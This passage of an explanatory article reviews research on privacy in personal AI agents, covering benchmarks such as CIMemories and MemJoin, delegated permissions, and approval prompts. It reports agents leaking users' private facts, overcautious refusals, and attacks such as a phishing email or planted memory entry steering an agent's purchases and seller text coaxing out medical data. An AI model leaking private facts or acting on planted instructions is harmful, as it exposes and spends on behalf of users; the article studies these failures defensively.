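| Profile and categories from a list of 810 | 4.20 | 88% |
| Profile and keywords, best setting | 4.27 | 95% |
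| Profile and full history | 4.32 | 100% |

With the finest categories, the agent achieved 97.2% of its score with the full history, which is the figure Maeda and colleagues emphasise. That figure overstates the result, because an agent that received nothing achieved 53% of the same score. The 88% in the table is a fairer measure, and it is still impressive for such a large reduction in detail. The categories also made the agent faster and cheaper to run than the full history did.

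The scores only roughly indicate what people would think, since the model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.5 with the average human ratings. The test also asked for ideas about where to go, and broad interests are well suited to that task. An agent couldn't learn from a category such as "air travel" that Maya must avoid overnight connections.

The privacy benefit is harder to judge because Maeda and colleagues didn't simulate an attack. They designed a permission system but didn't build it. Every level includes the basic profile, which contains the user's name, date of birth and home address, though an agent that suggests hot springs hardly needs these. The detailed history also went to GPT-5 nano, the cloud model that selected the categories. The researchers used it as a stand-in for future models that could do this work on the user's device.

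### When the travel agent calls a hotel agent

Maya may never learn about some of the agents that handle her information. Kochar and colleagues describe an orchestrator that reads the user's calendar and gives a trip booking to a travel agent, which then sends the user's name and dates to a hotel agent. The user typically knows about only the first agent in the chain.

An agent that delegates a task to another should pass on only some of its permissions. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, prohibits an agent from passing on more permission than it has. It also requires systems to check the whole chain of delegation and recommends time limits on permissions. For example, a travel agent with access only to Maya's travel entries could let the hotel agent read her arrival time for two days, but could not give it access to her health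 entries.

Cryptography can prevent agents from widening the permissions they receive. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes CAPMAS, a system that uses Macaroons, which are tokens that a holder can restrict further but not broaden. The initial permissions can still be too broad, because a language model may choose them.

Such a chain is hard to build across companies. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no production-ready standard lets every service in a chain of agents verify that a particular person granted the authority. A hotel's system might confirm that a travel agent contacted it but not that Maya had authorised the request.

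Even a perfect token limits only what the hotel agent can fetch, so the travel agent can still tell it more. The surest way to keep a fact from the hotel agent is to withhold it from every agent that might contact the hotel.

### Privacy preferences that travel with the data

When an agent has to share information, it can at least send the user's privacy preferences along with it. MCP and A2A have no dedicated fields for these preferences, so Kochar and colleagues put them in both protocols' general-purpose metadata fields. They built eight prototypes using the example of Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that tells websites not to sell or share the visitor's data.

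In one prototype, a user asks for help planning a trip to Japan. The orchestrator sends the request to a search agent, which calls a search tool, and another agent turns the results into an itinerary. The orchestrator attaches the user's privacy preference to every message and tool call. When the MCP server receives the preference, it refuses to save the trip to the user's profile, log the interaction or read the user's history. The user receives the same itinerary with or without the preference.

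This works because the researchers programmed the server to obey the preference. Another prototype includes parties that may ignore it. In it, an agent researches a phone by querying eight publishers through a model provider's software. The publishers that honour the preference stop logging the queries, but the provider's log stays much the same. If any agent along the way fails to pass the preference on, later parties never receive it. A party that records who has set the preference also gains another fact about the user.

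Software on Maya's side can withhold a fact, or require agents to send everything through a gateway that checks it. An agent with another route to the internet can bypass the gateway. Once the hotel agent has her name and dates, the company that runs it decides whether to keep them, combine them with other data or pass them on. The company may confirm that it received her preference, but Kochar and colleagues point out that an acknowledgement doesn't prove compliance.

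A party can also honour a preference and still do most of what the user wanted to prevent. In a third prototype, a classifier infers facts about a user's health and finances from ordinary searches. The preference stops the system from saving these inferences, but the classifier still makes them.

The law can give companies a reason to comply. The browser signal Do Not Track relied on voluntary cooperation and failed. Global Privacy Control, a later signal, has legal force in some US states, and the attorneys general of California, Colorado and Connecticut have brought enforcement actions over it. But most states have no comprehensive privacy law, and a hotel agent abroad might ignore the signal without consequences.

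Data can also leak on the way to the model. Some agents send their requests through routers, services that forward each request to whichever model provider is cheap or available. The router can read everything in the request. Kochar and colleagues cite a study in which Hanzhi Liu and colleagues examined 428 routers, mostly from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. Nine injected malicious code, and 17 accessed the researchers' cloud credentials.

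### What a task needs before it is done

A more basic problem with all these limits is that someone has to decide what an agent needs before it has done the work. It is reasonable for a filter to hide Maya's epilepsy from a flight search, but the diagnosis matters once the search returns the $310 fare with a night in an airport.

AirGapAgent protected less private information when the task was described vaguely. In one experiment, the researchers told the system only the general area, such as health care or recommendations, instead of the specific task. The average share of private facts protected fell from 97% to 69%, even though nobody was trying to trick the agent.

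| Task | Protected with a specific description | Protected with only the general area |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer questions before a doctor's appointment | 100% | 100% |
| Book a restaurant table | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Answer a pharmacist's questions about a flu vaccine | 99.7% | 56.7% |
| Get holiday ideas | 95.0% | 53.2% |

The doctor and the pharmacist both come under health care, so the minimiser probably gave both of them the information a doctor would need. People often give vague instructions such as "sort out my trip", so a minimiser that works from the user's first message may release far too much. A narrower instruction reduces this risk but makes the minimiser more likely to withhold something that turns out to matter.

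The filter could run again when the overnight fare appears, but it would then have to read text from the airline, one of the parties it is supposed to guard against. AirGapAgent deliberately keeps such text away from the filter. A dishonest seller could write in the fare description that passengers must disclose any medical conditions.

The travel agent could instead ask Maya whether she would accept a night in an airport, but only if it realised the question was worth asking. If it asked about every layover and departure time, she would develop prompt fatigue.

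Alternatively, a firewall could give the filter only a few structured facts about each fare, such as the departure time and the length of any connection. An airline could still enter a false time, but it could not add a persuasive story. The filter could then compare these facts with all of Maya's entries and tell the travel agent only to reject the fare or ask her about it. After several rejections, the agent could work out that she avoids overnight connections, though not why. Testing such a filter would require tasks whose requirements change partway through, whereas each conversation in the AirGapAgent study had one question and one answer.

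## Whether agents withhold what a task does not need

An agent may need an entry for one message and have to leave it out of the next, so limiting what the agent can read doesn't solve the whole problem. Maya's mail agent would have to read about her epilepsy to help her write to a doctor. When it later writes to her hotel or her employer, only the agent's judgment keeps the diagnosis out of the email.

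### The five parameters of contextual integrity

Contextual integrity describes each flow of information by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle (the condition under which the information passes from sender to recipient). *CIDER* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to specify the scenarios in a study of what people are willing to disclose.

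Suppose Maya asks her mail agent to send two emails about the wedding, one to the hotel requesting a late check-in and a quiet room, and one to her manager requesting Friday off.

| Parameter | Email to the hotel | Email to her employer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sender | Maya, through her mail agent | Maya, through her mail agent |
| Recipient | The reception desk | Her manager |
| Subject | Maya | Maya |
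| Type of information | Arrival time and room preference | Date of absence |
| Transmission principle | The hotel uses it only to prepare her stay | The manager uses it only to decide on her leave |

Neither email needs her diagnosis, her budget or her savings goal. But a change in one or two parameters can make the diagnosis appropriate to share. If Maya wrote in confidence to her company's occupational health nurse to ask for different shifts, the nurse would need to know about the epilepsy. Compared with an email telling her manager, the sender, subject and type of information would be the same. The recipient and the transmission principle would differ, which a label marking epilepsy as "private" can't capture.

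### How CIMemories tests disclosure

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models make these distinctions when they have read everything about a user. A language model wrote profiles of ten fictional people. Each profile covers three life events, such as a promotion or a spouse's affair, and contains an average of 147 facts about subjects such as health, money, housing and legal matters.

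The researchers wrote 49 tasks, each with a purpose and a recipient, such as applying to a loan officer for a bank loan. They had GPT-5 label which facts each message needed, answering as three kinds of people from Alan Westin's privacy surveys: one who distrusts organisations that collect personal data, one who weighs the costs and benefits, and one who isn't worried. GPT-5 labelled each fact for each task ten times in each role, and the researchers kept only the unanimous labels. They also dropped tasks for which a profile had nothing to share or nothing to withhold, which left about 46 tasks per profile. The average task had 7 facts to share, 84 to withhold and 56 left unscored.

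Each model received the whole profile and wrote five versions of every message. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, checked which facts each version revealed. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that a message included. The violation rate is the share of facts that the model revealed in at least one version of a message that should have withheld them.

| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
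| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

Some bizarre leaks included a message to an emergency room that mentioned a withheld $3,500 bonus and one to a landlord that mentioned a suspended nursing licence. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Their instructions were to consider the stored facts when writing, with no mention of privacy, which may have encouraged oversharing.

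The results for these eight models are weak evidence for Mireshghallah and colleagues' argument that lower violation rates often mean lower completeness. The correlation between the two measures is only about 0.35, and it becomes slightly negative without GPT-4o. GPT-5 did better than Mistral 7B on both.

The trade-off is clearer within a single model. When the researchers told GPT-5 to include only the absolute minimum, it leaked less but also left out more of what the recipient needed. Reasoning before writing was more promising, since Qwen-3 30B then committed fewer violations with almost no loss of completeness.

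### Why leaks accumulate

Even a small chance of a leak adds up over many messages. If an agent has a probability *p* of revealing a certain fact in each message, the probability that it does so at least once in *n* messages is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In CIMemories, the average fact is off-limits in about 26 tasks. If *p*, the chance of revealing that fact in any one message, were 0.5%, the agent would have a 12% chance of revealing it at least once in 26 messages. If the agent wrote five versions of each message, or 130 in total, the chance would be 48%.

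GPT-5's violation rate was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40, with one version of each message. The low first figure exaggerates the growth. If every task had exposed 0.1% of the facts, 40 tasks could have exposed at most 4%, so the first task must have exposed unusually few. Still, 9.6% of a profile is about 14 facts, or about one newly exposed fact for every three messages.

With five versions of each message, the leak rate rose from 9.6% to 25.1%. It would have stayed at 9.6% if GPT-5 had leaked the same facts each time, and reached about 40% if every fact had been equally likely to leak. Some facts were therefore much more likely to leak than others, but a user couldn't tell which ones from a single draft. Maya's agent sends each email once, so 9.6% is the better guide to what she would experience.

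Those 14 facts would go to many recipients, so none would learn them all, but Maya also couldn't discover the total by checking any one email. The risk grows as her personal context model does. In a separate test with five profiles, the researchers kept the number of necessary facts constant and added more facts that GPT-5 should withhold. Violations rose steadily while completeness stayed the same.

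### Facts that seem relevant

GPT-5 often chose the right subject for a message but misjudged which details to include. When writing to a financial aid office, it shared 81.7% of the necessary financial facts but revealed 14.3% of the unnecessary ones in at least one version. An agent like this might never tell Maya's hotel about her house deposit, but might tell a mortgage broker in an email that she once missed a credit card payment.

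*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern among agents in a shared workplace system. Its 265 scenarios involve decisions such as assigning work or discharging a hospital patient. Each scenario includes facts the decision depends on, distractors that seem relevant but shouldn't affect the decision, and unrelated personal facts. The agents were more likely to pass on the distractors than the unrelated facts.

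A filter for obviously sensitive subjects would therefore miss many of the most likely leaks. Some of the hardest cases combine a necessary fact with a private one. A colleague scheduling a meeting needs to know that someone is busy from ten to eleven, but not that they have a medical appointment. Maya's mail agent would face the same problem if her calendar said "Friday off, neurologist in the morning, then flight".

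The researchers also labelled which users were entitled to know each fact, because a fact can be necessary for a task and still reach the wrong colleague. They compared a single agent that could read everything with two systems that gave each user a separate agent. In one, the agents talked to each other directly, and in the other, they talked through a coordinator. Separating the data cut violations substantially, largely because the agents shared less of everything. With memory, agents were better at choosing appropriate facts, but they also shared more facts with users who shouldn't have had them.

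Every task could be solved without revealing anything inappropriate, yet each design or safeguard that reduced violations also made the system less useful. This suggests that the trade-off comes from the models' poor judgment rather than from the tasks. Gupta and colleagues measured violations in what an agent gathered before making its decision, so some inappropriate facts might not have appeared in the final answer. This is a reasonable test of internal sharing, but the results are not directly comparable with the rates for finished messages in CIMemories.

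### Conversations between two agents

Maya's mail agent may have to answer questions from a hotel's agent, which gives it more chances to say too much. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) turned CIMemories into conversations between two agents, each with its own user's profile. One agent started the task and the other played the recipient, such as a landlord or a psychiatrist. Ten profiles, nine possible partners for each and 49 tasks gave 4,410 combinations.

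Models that shared more of the necessary facts also leaked more of the off-limits ones. The non-reasoning version of Qwen3 4B shared 45.6% of the necessary facts and leaked 4.7% of the off-limits ones over six turns. Llama 3.1 8B shared only 24.5% and leaked 0.8%. If each conversation had about 84 off-limits facts, as in CIMemories, Qwen would leak roughly four of them and Llama less than one.

Agents leaked up to three times as much information in six-turn conversations as in one-turn conversations. An agent that sends a hotel a booking form therefore has an advantage over one that chats with the hotel's agent, because the form limits in advance what the hotel can ask.

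Sharma and colleagues also conclude that reasoning models leak more, which conflicts with the CIMemories result for Qwen-3 30B, but their evidence is weak. The reasoning version of Qwen3 8B leaked more than the non-reasoning version (2.2% against 1.8%), but it also shared more of the necessary facts. The reasoning version of Qwen3 4B leaked 4.0%, which is between the two average rates the paper gives for the non-reasoning version, 4.7% and 3.6%.

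The researchers call the link between capability and leakage a structural feature of current agentic systems. They tested seven open models from two families, which is too few to establish that, especially since the largest has 70 billion parameters and larger models often leaked less. But *CI-Work*, a benchmark of agents that handle company documents, found a similar pattern in frontier models. Violation rates ranged from 15.8% to 50.9%, and the more useful agents often committed more violations.

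### Facts that reveal more in combination

An agent can also reveal something that isn't in any stored entry. Suppose Maya's model contains the entries "no overnight connections", "doesn't drive" and "asks venues about strobe lights". Each is useful and fairly harmless, but together they suggest epilepsy. Storing the consequences of a diagnosis instead of the diagnosis therefore protects her less as more of them are stored.

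In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called MemJoin to test this. In one example, a user mentions the date of an appointment in one session and a booking code in another. In a third session, a public directory shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. No single session reveals that the user is in counselling, but the three together do. Later, the user asks for something ordinary, such as a packing list.

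The benchmark has 288 such cases. Six memory systems processed the sessions in order, then each retrieved up to five items for the later task. The small model Qwen3.5-9B, instructed not to volunteer private facts, wrote three answers per case. A case counted as a disclosure if at least two of the three answers stated the service, the place and the date and linked them to the right person.

The disclosure rate was 5.9% to 13.9% with the memory systems, and 22.9% when the model received the full history. A memory system can have a low rate because it fails to supply the necessary pieces, even if it does nothing to protect private information. LangMem had the lowest rate, but it supplied all the necessary pieces in only 60.2% of trials. When it did, 13.8% of the answers disclosed the secret, near the top of the range for the other systems.

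Disclosure depended on the links between records as well as their contents. In 207 cases, the researchers replaced the names and identifiers that connected the records but left the service, place and date visible. Disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with a system called A-Mem and from 15.0% to 1.9% with MemGPT.

They also tried several safeguards. The table shows the results for A-Mem.

| Safeguard | Cases disclosed | Tasks completed |
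| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13.9% | 20.1% |
| Stronger privacy instruction | 13.2% | 20.2% |
| Remove links between records | 5.6% | 19.2% |
| Mask personal details | 0% | 5.2% |
| Supply only the best-matching record | 0% | 13.2% |
| Filter the finished answer | 0% | 27.8% |

The filter appeared to do best, but it received information about what each task permitted, which Maya's mail agent wouldn't have. Some tasks also counted as complete only if the answer left out unrelated personal details, so deleting those details automatically improved the completion rate. The filter brought no similar gain on tasks judged by their content. The model completed 12.8% of the tasks with no history at all, and fewer when personal details were masked.

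A model that completes only a fifth of its tasks does not represent the best current agents well. Yang and colleagues also tested six other models of up to 31 billion parameters and found disclosures with every memory system. Larger models might be better at keeping such secrets but also at inferring them. The researchers had not yet systematically checked the answers by hand or studied real users.

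### Training models to withhold

Because prompts and filters have these drawbacks, some researchers train models to better judge what to disclose. An earlier method, CI-RL, gives a model a single reward for each answer, equal to the share of necessary facts it included minus the share of inappropriate facts it revealed. An answer that included three of four necessary facts and one of ten inappropriate ones would get 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65. The reward doesn't identify which fact the model should have left out.

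*It Takes Two* (2026) describes a method called SelfCI that gives more detailed feedback. The model first writes explanations of why each fact in a training example should or shouldn't appear in the answer. The researchers then use two copies of the model as teachers. One reads the reasons to share and the other reads the reasons to withhold. At each word, training pushes the original model towards answers that both teachers consider likely. If the teachers' probabilities stay fixed, the target is proportional to

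(sharing teacher's probability)^λ × (withholding teacher's probability)^(1 − λ)

where λ sets the balance between sharing and withholding. Suppose Maya's agent is writing to the hotel and can mention a quiet room, mention her diagnosis or stop. The sharing teacher gives these options probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the withholding teacher gives them 0.40, 0.02 and 0.58. With λ = 0.5, the combined probabilities are about 61%, 10% and 30%. The quiet room wins because both teachers find it acceptable, while the diagnosis falls to a third of what the first teacher gave it.

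A low leakage rate is only useful if the messages still contain what the recipient needs. *It Takes Two* reports that SelfCI achieved a better combination of low leakage and needed information than CI-RL and another training method. The advantage held in tests unlike the training examples, including some where private information about the user had accumulated, as it would in Maya's personal context model. In MemJoin, by contrast, a model trained with CI-RL disclosed less than the original model but completed fewer of the tasks judged by their content.

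Other training can have the opposite effect. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the same models on 3,000 office tasks. One version learned to ask before looking through the user's emails and files, while the other learned to use whatever seemed helpful without asking. The training examples contained no privacy violations.

The second version became much worse at unrelated privacy decisions. On PrivacyLens, a benchmark in which models choose how to act in 493 scenarios, its accuracy fell by an average of 70.2% relative to the original. On CIMemories, it fell by 15%. The versions trained to ask barely changed. The CIMemories result is probably more relevant to Maya's emails, because models write messages in that benchmark instead of choosing an option.

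Ordinary training data can cause similar damage. Training GPT-4o mini on empathetic conversations lowered its accuracy on PrivacyLens by 24.3%, and training it on customer support conversations lowered it by 17.1%. Models trained on either kind of data scored almost the same as before on a test of harmful requests. A company could therefore train its mail agent to be warmer or more proactive, run the usual safety tests, and not notice that the agent had become indiscreet. Goel and colleagues tested mostly older OpenAI models, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

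### Whether people agree with the labels

All these scores depend on a judgment about what an agent should have withheld. In CIMemories, GPT-5 made that judgment, which may have raised its own score because it was tested against its own labels. The researchers required unanimous labels, which limited the test to clear violations but excluded the difficult cases, which made up over a third of the facts in an average task. The unanimous labels also came from one model playing three roles, so they don't show that people would agree.

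People who checked Gupta and colleagues' scenarios agreed with 86.5% of the labels for appropriateness and 80.6% of the labels for who could see a fact. The scenarios were written by hand and based on workplace rules, so agreement on more personal matters could easily be lower.

Guo and colleagues measured how much people differ in their comfort with the sharing of private information. They gave 169 participants scenarios such as a coach telling a friend about an athlete's medical problem. For each scenario, participants said which of nine versions of the message they would be comfortable with. The versions combined three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability.

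Participants accepted half of the messages, even though all the scenarios came from a collection of privacy violations. They accepted 74% of the vaguest, most anonymous versions and 29% of the most detailed, fully identified ones. On average, two people who judged the same scenario agreed on 59% of the versions, compared with about 54% if they had answered at random according to each version's overall acceptance rate. A benchmark with one correct answer for everyone will therefore flag some choices that the user would have been happy with and miss others that the user would have minded.

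The study could also help show whether people judge an AI assistant's disclosures as they would a person's. For 85 participants, the sender's AI assistant shared the information, and for the other 84, the sender shared it personally. The overall acceptance rates combine the two groups, so they don't show whether the groups differed. If individual acceptance rates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the groups would also be too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 11 points.

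Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because the instructions said that the assistant would send the message automatically. Participants might object to the lack of a final check rather than to the AI. A third group, in which the assistant wrote the message and the sender approved it, would separate these explanations.

Agents could instead learn each user's boundaries. With no information about a participant, GPT-5.4 predicted 61.9% of their answers correctly. After seeing their answers to six other scenarios, it predicted 72.5% correctly. Maya's past disclosure decisions would therefore be worth storing in her personal context model, although an agent relying on them would still be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

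### The cost of withholding too much

An agent can avoid every leak by sending an empty email, so a low violation rate means little unless the agent also includes the facts the task needs. None of the models in CIMemories included 60% of the necessary facts on average. That figure probably overstates how much the models left out, because the checker counted a fact only if the message stated its full value. A message that said "my medication changed recently" without the date might have been good enough. The same rule misses some leaks, because an employer can learn as much from a hint about a diagnosis as from its name.

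Models also tend to be too cautious when they badly mispredict personal boundaries. Guo and colleagues found 433 predictions in which a model got all nine versions wrong. In 261 of these, the model rejected every version when the participant would have accepted them all. The reverse happened in only 64.

Making a message vaguer helps less when the recipient knows whom it is about. For fully identified people, removing the detail raised acceptance only from 29% to 37%. Maya's emails carry her name, so if she doesn't want her manager to know about her health, she may object to "I have a medical issue" almost as much as to the diagnosis.

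The two kinds of mistake also do different amounts of harm. If Maya's agent leaves her arrival time out of an email to the hotel, the hotel can ask for it, but she can't take back a diagnosis the agent has revealed to her manager. Leaving her epilepsy out of a message to an emergency room, however, could be far more dangerous than a leak.

A training reward can determine how heavily omissions and leaks are penalized without anyone intending it. Under the CI-RL formula, with 7 facts to share and 84 to withhold, omitting one necessary fact lowers the reward by 1/7 of a point and leaking one inappropriate fact lowers it by 1/84, so one omission is penalized as much as twelve leaks. That balance might be right for the emergency room, but it would be terrible for the email to her manager.

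## When an agent may act without asking the user

Suppose Maya's AI travel agent has found a $420 noon flight to a wedding and is 95% sure that she would choose it. Maya still hasn't given it permission to spend her money. An accurate personal context model makes it easy to mistake a good prediction for permission, because the better an agent knows her, the more pointless its questions seem.

An agent's authority to act is separate from its ability to predict what the user would choose. Maya could let the agent buy any direct flight under $450 even though it can't tell which one she would like best. And an agent that has read years of her messages might correctly predict that she would lend her brother $500, but have no authority to send the money.

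### Whether a confident prediction can replace approval

The best argument for letting an agent act on predictions is that a user's approval is often weaker evidence of what they want than it seems. By the twentieth request of the day, Maya may click "approve" without reading, and a prediction based on years of her choices could be a better guide than that click. Questions also interrupt her, and a cheap fare may sell out while the agent waits for an answer.

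A short calculation shows when asking is worthwhile. Let *P* be the probability that an action is what the user wants, *L* the loss if it isn't, *c* the cost of answering a question, and *q* the chance that the user would catch a mistake when asked. Asking prevents an average loss of (1 − *P*) × *q* × *L*. The agent does better without asking only if that amount is less than *c*, which means

*P* > 1 − *c* / (*qL*)

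Suppose that answering a question costs Maya a dollar's worth of attention.

| Action | Loss if wrong | Chance she catches a mistake | Confidence needed to skip the question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy a non-refundable ticket | $420 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Buy the same ticket when she barely reads the prompts | $420 | 10% | 97.6% |
| File a newsletter in the wrong folder | $2 | 100% | 50% |

The agent can act on a prediction for the newsletter without asking. GUM's confidence scores are too coarse to settle whether it should buy the ticket, because they come in steps of 0.1 and can't distinguish 97% from 99.8%. GUM's top-scoring entries in the email study were all correct, but there were too few of them to rule out an error rate of about 15%. Asking is less useful if the user reads the question carelessly, but even then 95% confidence isn't enough for the agent to buy the ticket without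 asking.

The calculation treats approval only as a way to find out what Maya wants, but she may also want to make the decision herself. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that an accurate model could help people do things that aren't good for them. For example, an agent could correctly predict that Maya will want expensive shoes at midnight and buy them for her, removing the effort she relies on to stop herself.

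The most serious objection is that treating a prediction as permission is insecure, because anyone who can change the prediction can grant the permission. A phishing email has already caused GUM to infer a false interest for one user, and a planted entry such as "always accepts hotel upgrades" would let a stranger spend Maya's money. The company that holds the model could do the same less noticeably by adjusting it to predict that she would accept a partner's offer.

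That objection seems decisive for purchases and messages to other people. Maya can get most of the convenience by giving permission in advance, for example to buy any direct flight under $450 that leaves after nine. The agent can then use its predictions to choose a flight within those limits. If she approves several similar bookings, it can suggest wider limits, but it shouldn't widen them itself. Kochar and colleagues propose a similar restriction, under which an agent can carry out the tasks a user has authorised but can't express preferences on the user's behalf.

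### When Gumbo interrupts

Gumbo, the assistant built on GUM, uses predictions for the smaller decision of whether to show the user a suggestion. When GUM adds an entry, Gumbo retrieves related ones and has a language model write five suggestions. It drops near-duplicates, then applies a rule from Eric Horvitz's 1999 work on mixed-initiative interfaces, in which either the person or the program can take the initiative. Horvitz also co-wrote the GUM paper.

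The rule uses four numbers. *P* is now the probability that the user would find some value in the suggestion, and *B* is the benefit if so. C_FP is the cost of a false alarm, when Gumbo interrupts with something unwanted. C_FN is the cost of a missed chance, when it keeps quiet about something the user needed. The expected values are

interrupting: P × B − (1 − P) × C_FP

keeping quiet: −P × C_FN

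Gumbo should interrupt if the first is greater than the second. Moving every term that contains *P* to one side gives

P × (B + C_FP + C_FN) > C_FP

and dividing by the bracket gives the threshold:

P > C_FP / (B + C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose Gumbo wants to tell Maya about a shop near the wedding that rents formal clothes. With a benefit of 5, a false-alarm penalty of 4 and a missed-chance penalty of 2, the threshold is 4/11, or about 0.36. Gumbo would show the suggestion even if there were only a 40% chance that she wanted it, which is reasonable because she can easily ignore it. If she were in a job interview and the false-alarm penalty were 40, the threshold would be 40/47, or about 0.85.

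Gumbo could never reach that second threshold, because its language model rates each cost and benefit from 1 to 10. The highest possible threshold is 10/(1 + 10 + 1), or about 0.83, so a suggestion with a probability of 0.9 always passes, however disruptive it would be. This is tolerable for suggestions, but it would be a bigger problem if a developer reused the rule for purchases, because the worst mistake could count for only ten times as much as the most trivial one.

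The ratings can also count the same thing twice. The model separately rates how helpful the assistance would be and how much the user would suffer without it. For a deadline reminder, both ratings may describe the harm of missing the deadline. If *B* and C_FN are both 5 for this reason and the false-alarm cost is 4, the threshold is 4/14, or 0.29. Counting the harm once would give 4/9, or 0.44.

A more basic problem is that one language model estimates the probability, the benefit and both costs from the same entries, so one misunderstanding can distort all four. Suppose GUM concludes from a phishing email that Maya wants a timeshare. The model might put the probability that she would value an offer at 0.8. Because she seems interested, it might also rate the cost of a false alarm at only 4, which would set the threshold at 0.36 and easily allow the offer. If a person had fixed that cost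 at 40 beforehand, the threshold would have been 0.85 and the offer would not have been made. The developer or the user should therefore set the costs for anything more serious than a suggestion.

Shaikh and colleagues tested the accuracy of GUM's entries but not of these estimates. Participants in the screen study complained that Gumbo was too eager. It sometimes suggested things they were already doing or had finished, so it was probably overestimating how much help they needed. Gumbo also applies the rule to each suggestion separately, although a tenth interruption in an hour is more annoying than the first. When too many suggestions got through, the researchers limited Gumbo to one a minute, which still allows 480 in an eight-hour day.

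Gumbo also starts work on some suggestions before the user sees them, but it only takes steps without irreversible effects. It can look for a shop that rents suits, but it shouldn't order a suit, so the interruption rule never authorises a purchase.

The study barely tested this restriction. The researchers had switched off Gumbo's ability to control the computer, which they found slow and buggy, and its remaining tools, such as web search and image generation, couldn't have ordered a suit. It can also be hard to tell what is reversible, even for a web search. If an agent searches for "quiet hotels for people with epilepsy", Maya can't take that information back from the search company. Gumbo's external tools are off by default for privacy reasons.

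### Approval by type of action

A system can instead require approval for certain kinds of action, however confident the agent is. Kochar and colleagues suggest sorting tasks by how sensitive the data is, how serious the consequences are and whether anyone can reverse them. The user then chooses which groups of tasks the agent can handle alone.

In one 2026 prototype, an agent books a weekend trip in six actions, two of which the platform starts on its own. Under the platform's default settings, four of the six ran without the user's approval. When the user's own preferences applied, the agent had to ask before doing anything the user hadn't explicitly allowed. The researchers built the defaults to illustrate common practice, so the four-of-six result doesn't measure how commercial products behave.

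The table lists the six actions, with a suggested setting for Maya.

| Action | Can she undo it? | Suggested setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search for flights | There is little to undo | Allow |
| Hold a hotel room | Usually, until a deadline | Allow if cancelling is free |
| Buy a non-refundable ticket | No | Ask, unless it falls within limits she has set |
| Send passport details to the airline | No | Ask, together with the ticket |
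| Track fares (started by the platform) | Yes | Allow if she wants it |
| Sign up for a newsletter (started by the platform) | Mostly, though the sender keeps her address | Refuse |

If Maya hadn't chosen any settings, the stricter rule would produce six questions for one weekend away. Kochar and colleagues warn of choice fatigue and don't want agents to interrupt users as often as cookie banners do on the web. Combining related questions would help. For example, Maya could decide about the ticket and the passport details together, since the airline may need both to complete the booking.

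A broad type of action can also include actions with very different consequences. "Send an email" covers both confirming a dinner and resigning from a job. A useful permission would therefore specify the recipients, the amount of money or the period it covers, although the user would have to set up each extra condition.

If the user isn't available to answer, the agent in the prototype declines the action. This is sensible for a purchase, but doing nothing can also be expensive. Suppose Maya has booked a hotel room for a wedding that is then postponed, and free cancellation ends at midnight. If the agent declines to cancel because she is asleep, she has to pay for the room. She could avoid this by giving the agent permission in advance to cancel bookings when the event they were for is postponed or canceled.

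An agent's permissions can also expand without the user doing anything. In another prototype, a person gives a productivity assistant access to files and web search. Six months later, an update adds one tool that sends email and another that tracks behaviour. To stop the assistant from using both immediately, the researchers added a check that keeps new kinds of tools off until the user approves them.

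Users often can't find out what they have allowed by default. Kochar and colleagues examined the documentation for 30 AI products and found that only 40% of the settings and actions had a documented default.

### How people answer approval prompts

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93% of permission prompts, and that they paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them.

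The 93% approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, because a perfectly careful user would have approved the same share if 93% of the requests were reasonable. A better test would include some requests that users ought to refuse and count how many they refused. Anthropic could see attention decline in ways that the approval rate doesn't capture, but its post gives no figures for this.

A high approval rate also isn't a good reason to stop asking about expensive actions. Suppose Maya refuses 7% of the $420 bookings her agent proposes, and each refused booking would have wasted the whole fare. Asking then saves her an average of about $29 per booking, far more than the dollar's worth of attention it takes. If a mistake would cost only $2 to fix, asking saves an average of 14 cents and isn't worth it.

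Anthropic also found that experienced users let the agent proceed automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupted it more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who never came to trust the agent may have stopped using it before they became experienced, which could explain part of the difference.

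This style of supervision would work less well for Maya's agents. A programmer who notices a mistake can often stop the agent and restore an earlier version of the file, but Maya can't take back an email her manager has already read, and she won't be watching if her agent works overnight. But a prompt like "Buy this ticket for $420?" is much easier to understand than a technical command, so she might judge her prompts better than many people would judge a programmer's.

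Kochar and colleagues note that Claude Code starts interactive sessions in a mode where a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones, approves them in the user's place. They consider this weaker than the control they recommend. It could still improve on a user who approves everything, but only if the classifier catches more serious mistakes than that user would, which can't be determined from the approval rate alone.

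Users may let an agent do more as they come to trust it, but the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the potential damage from a failure grows with the permissions a user has granted. The forum, an industry body, wants users to be able to revoke permissions as well as grant them. Expiry dates would help people who forget to revoke them. For example, Maya's permission to buy flights for the wedding could end on the day she travels.

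### Muse and Gemini Spark

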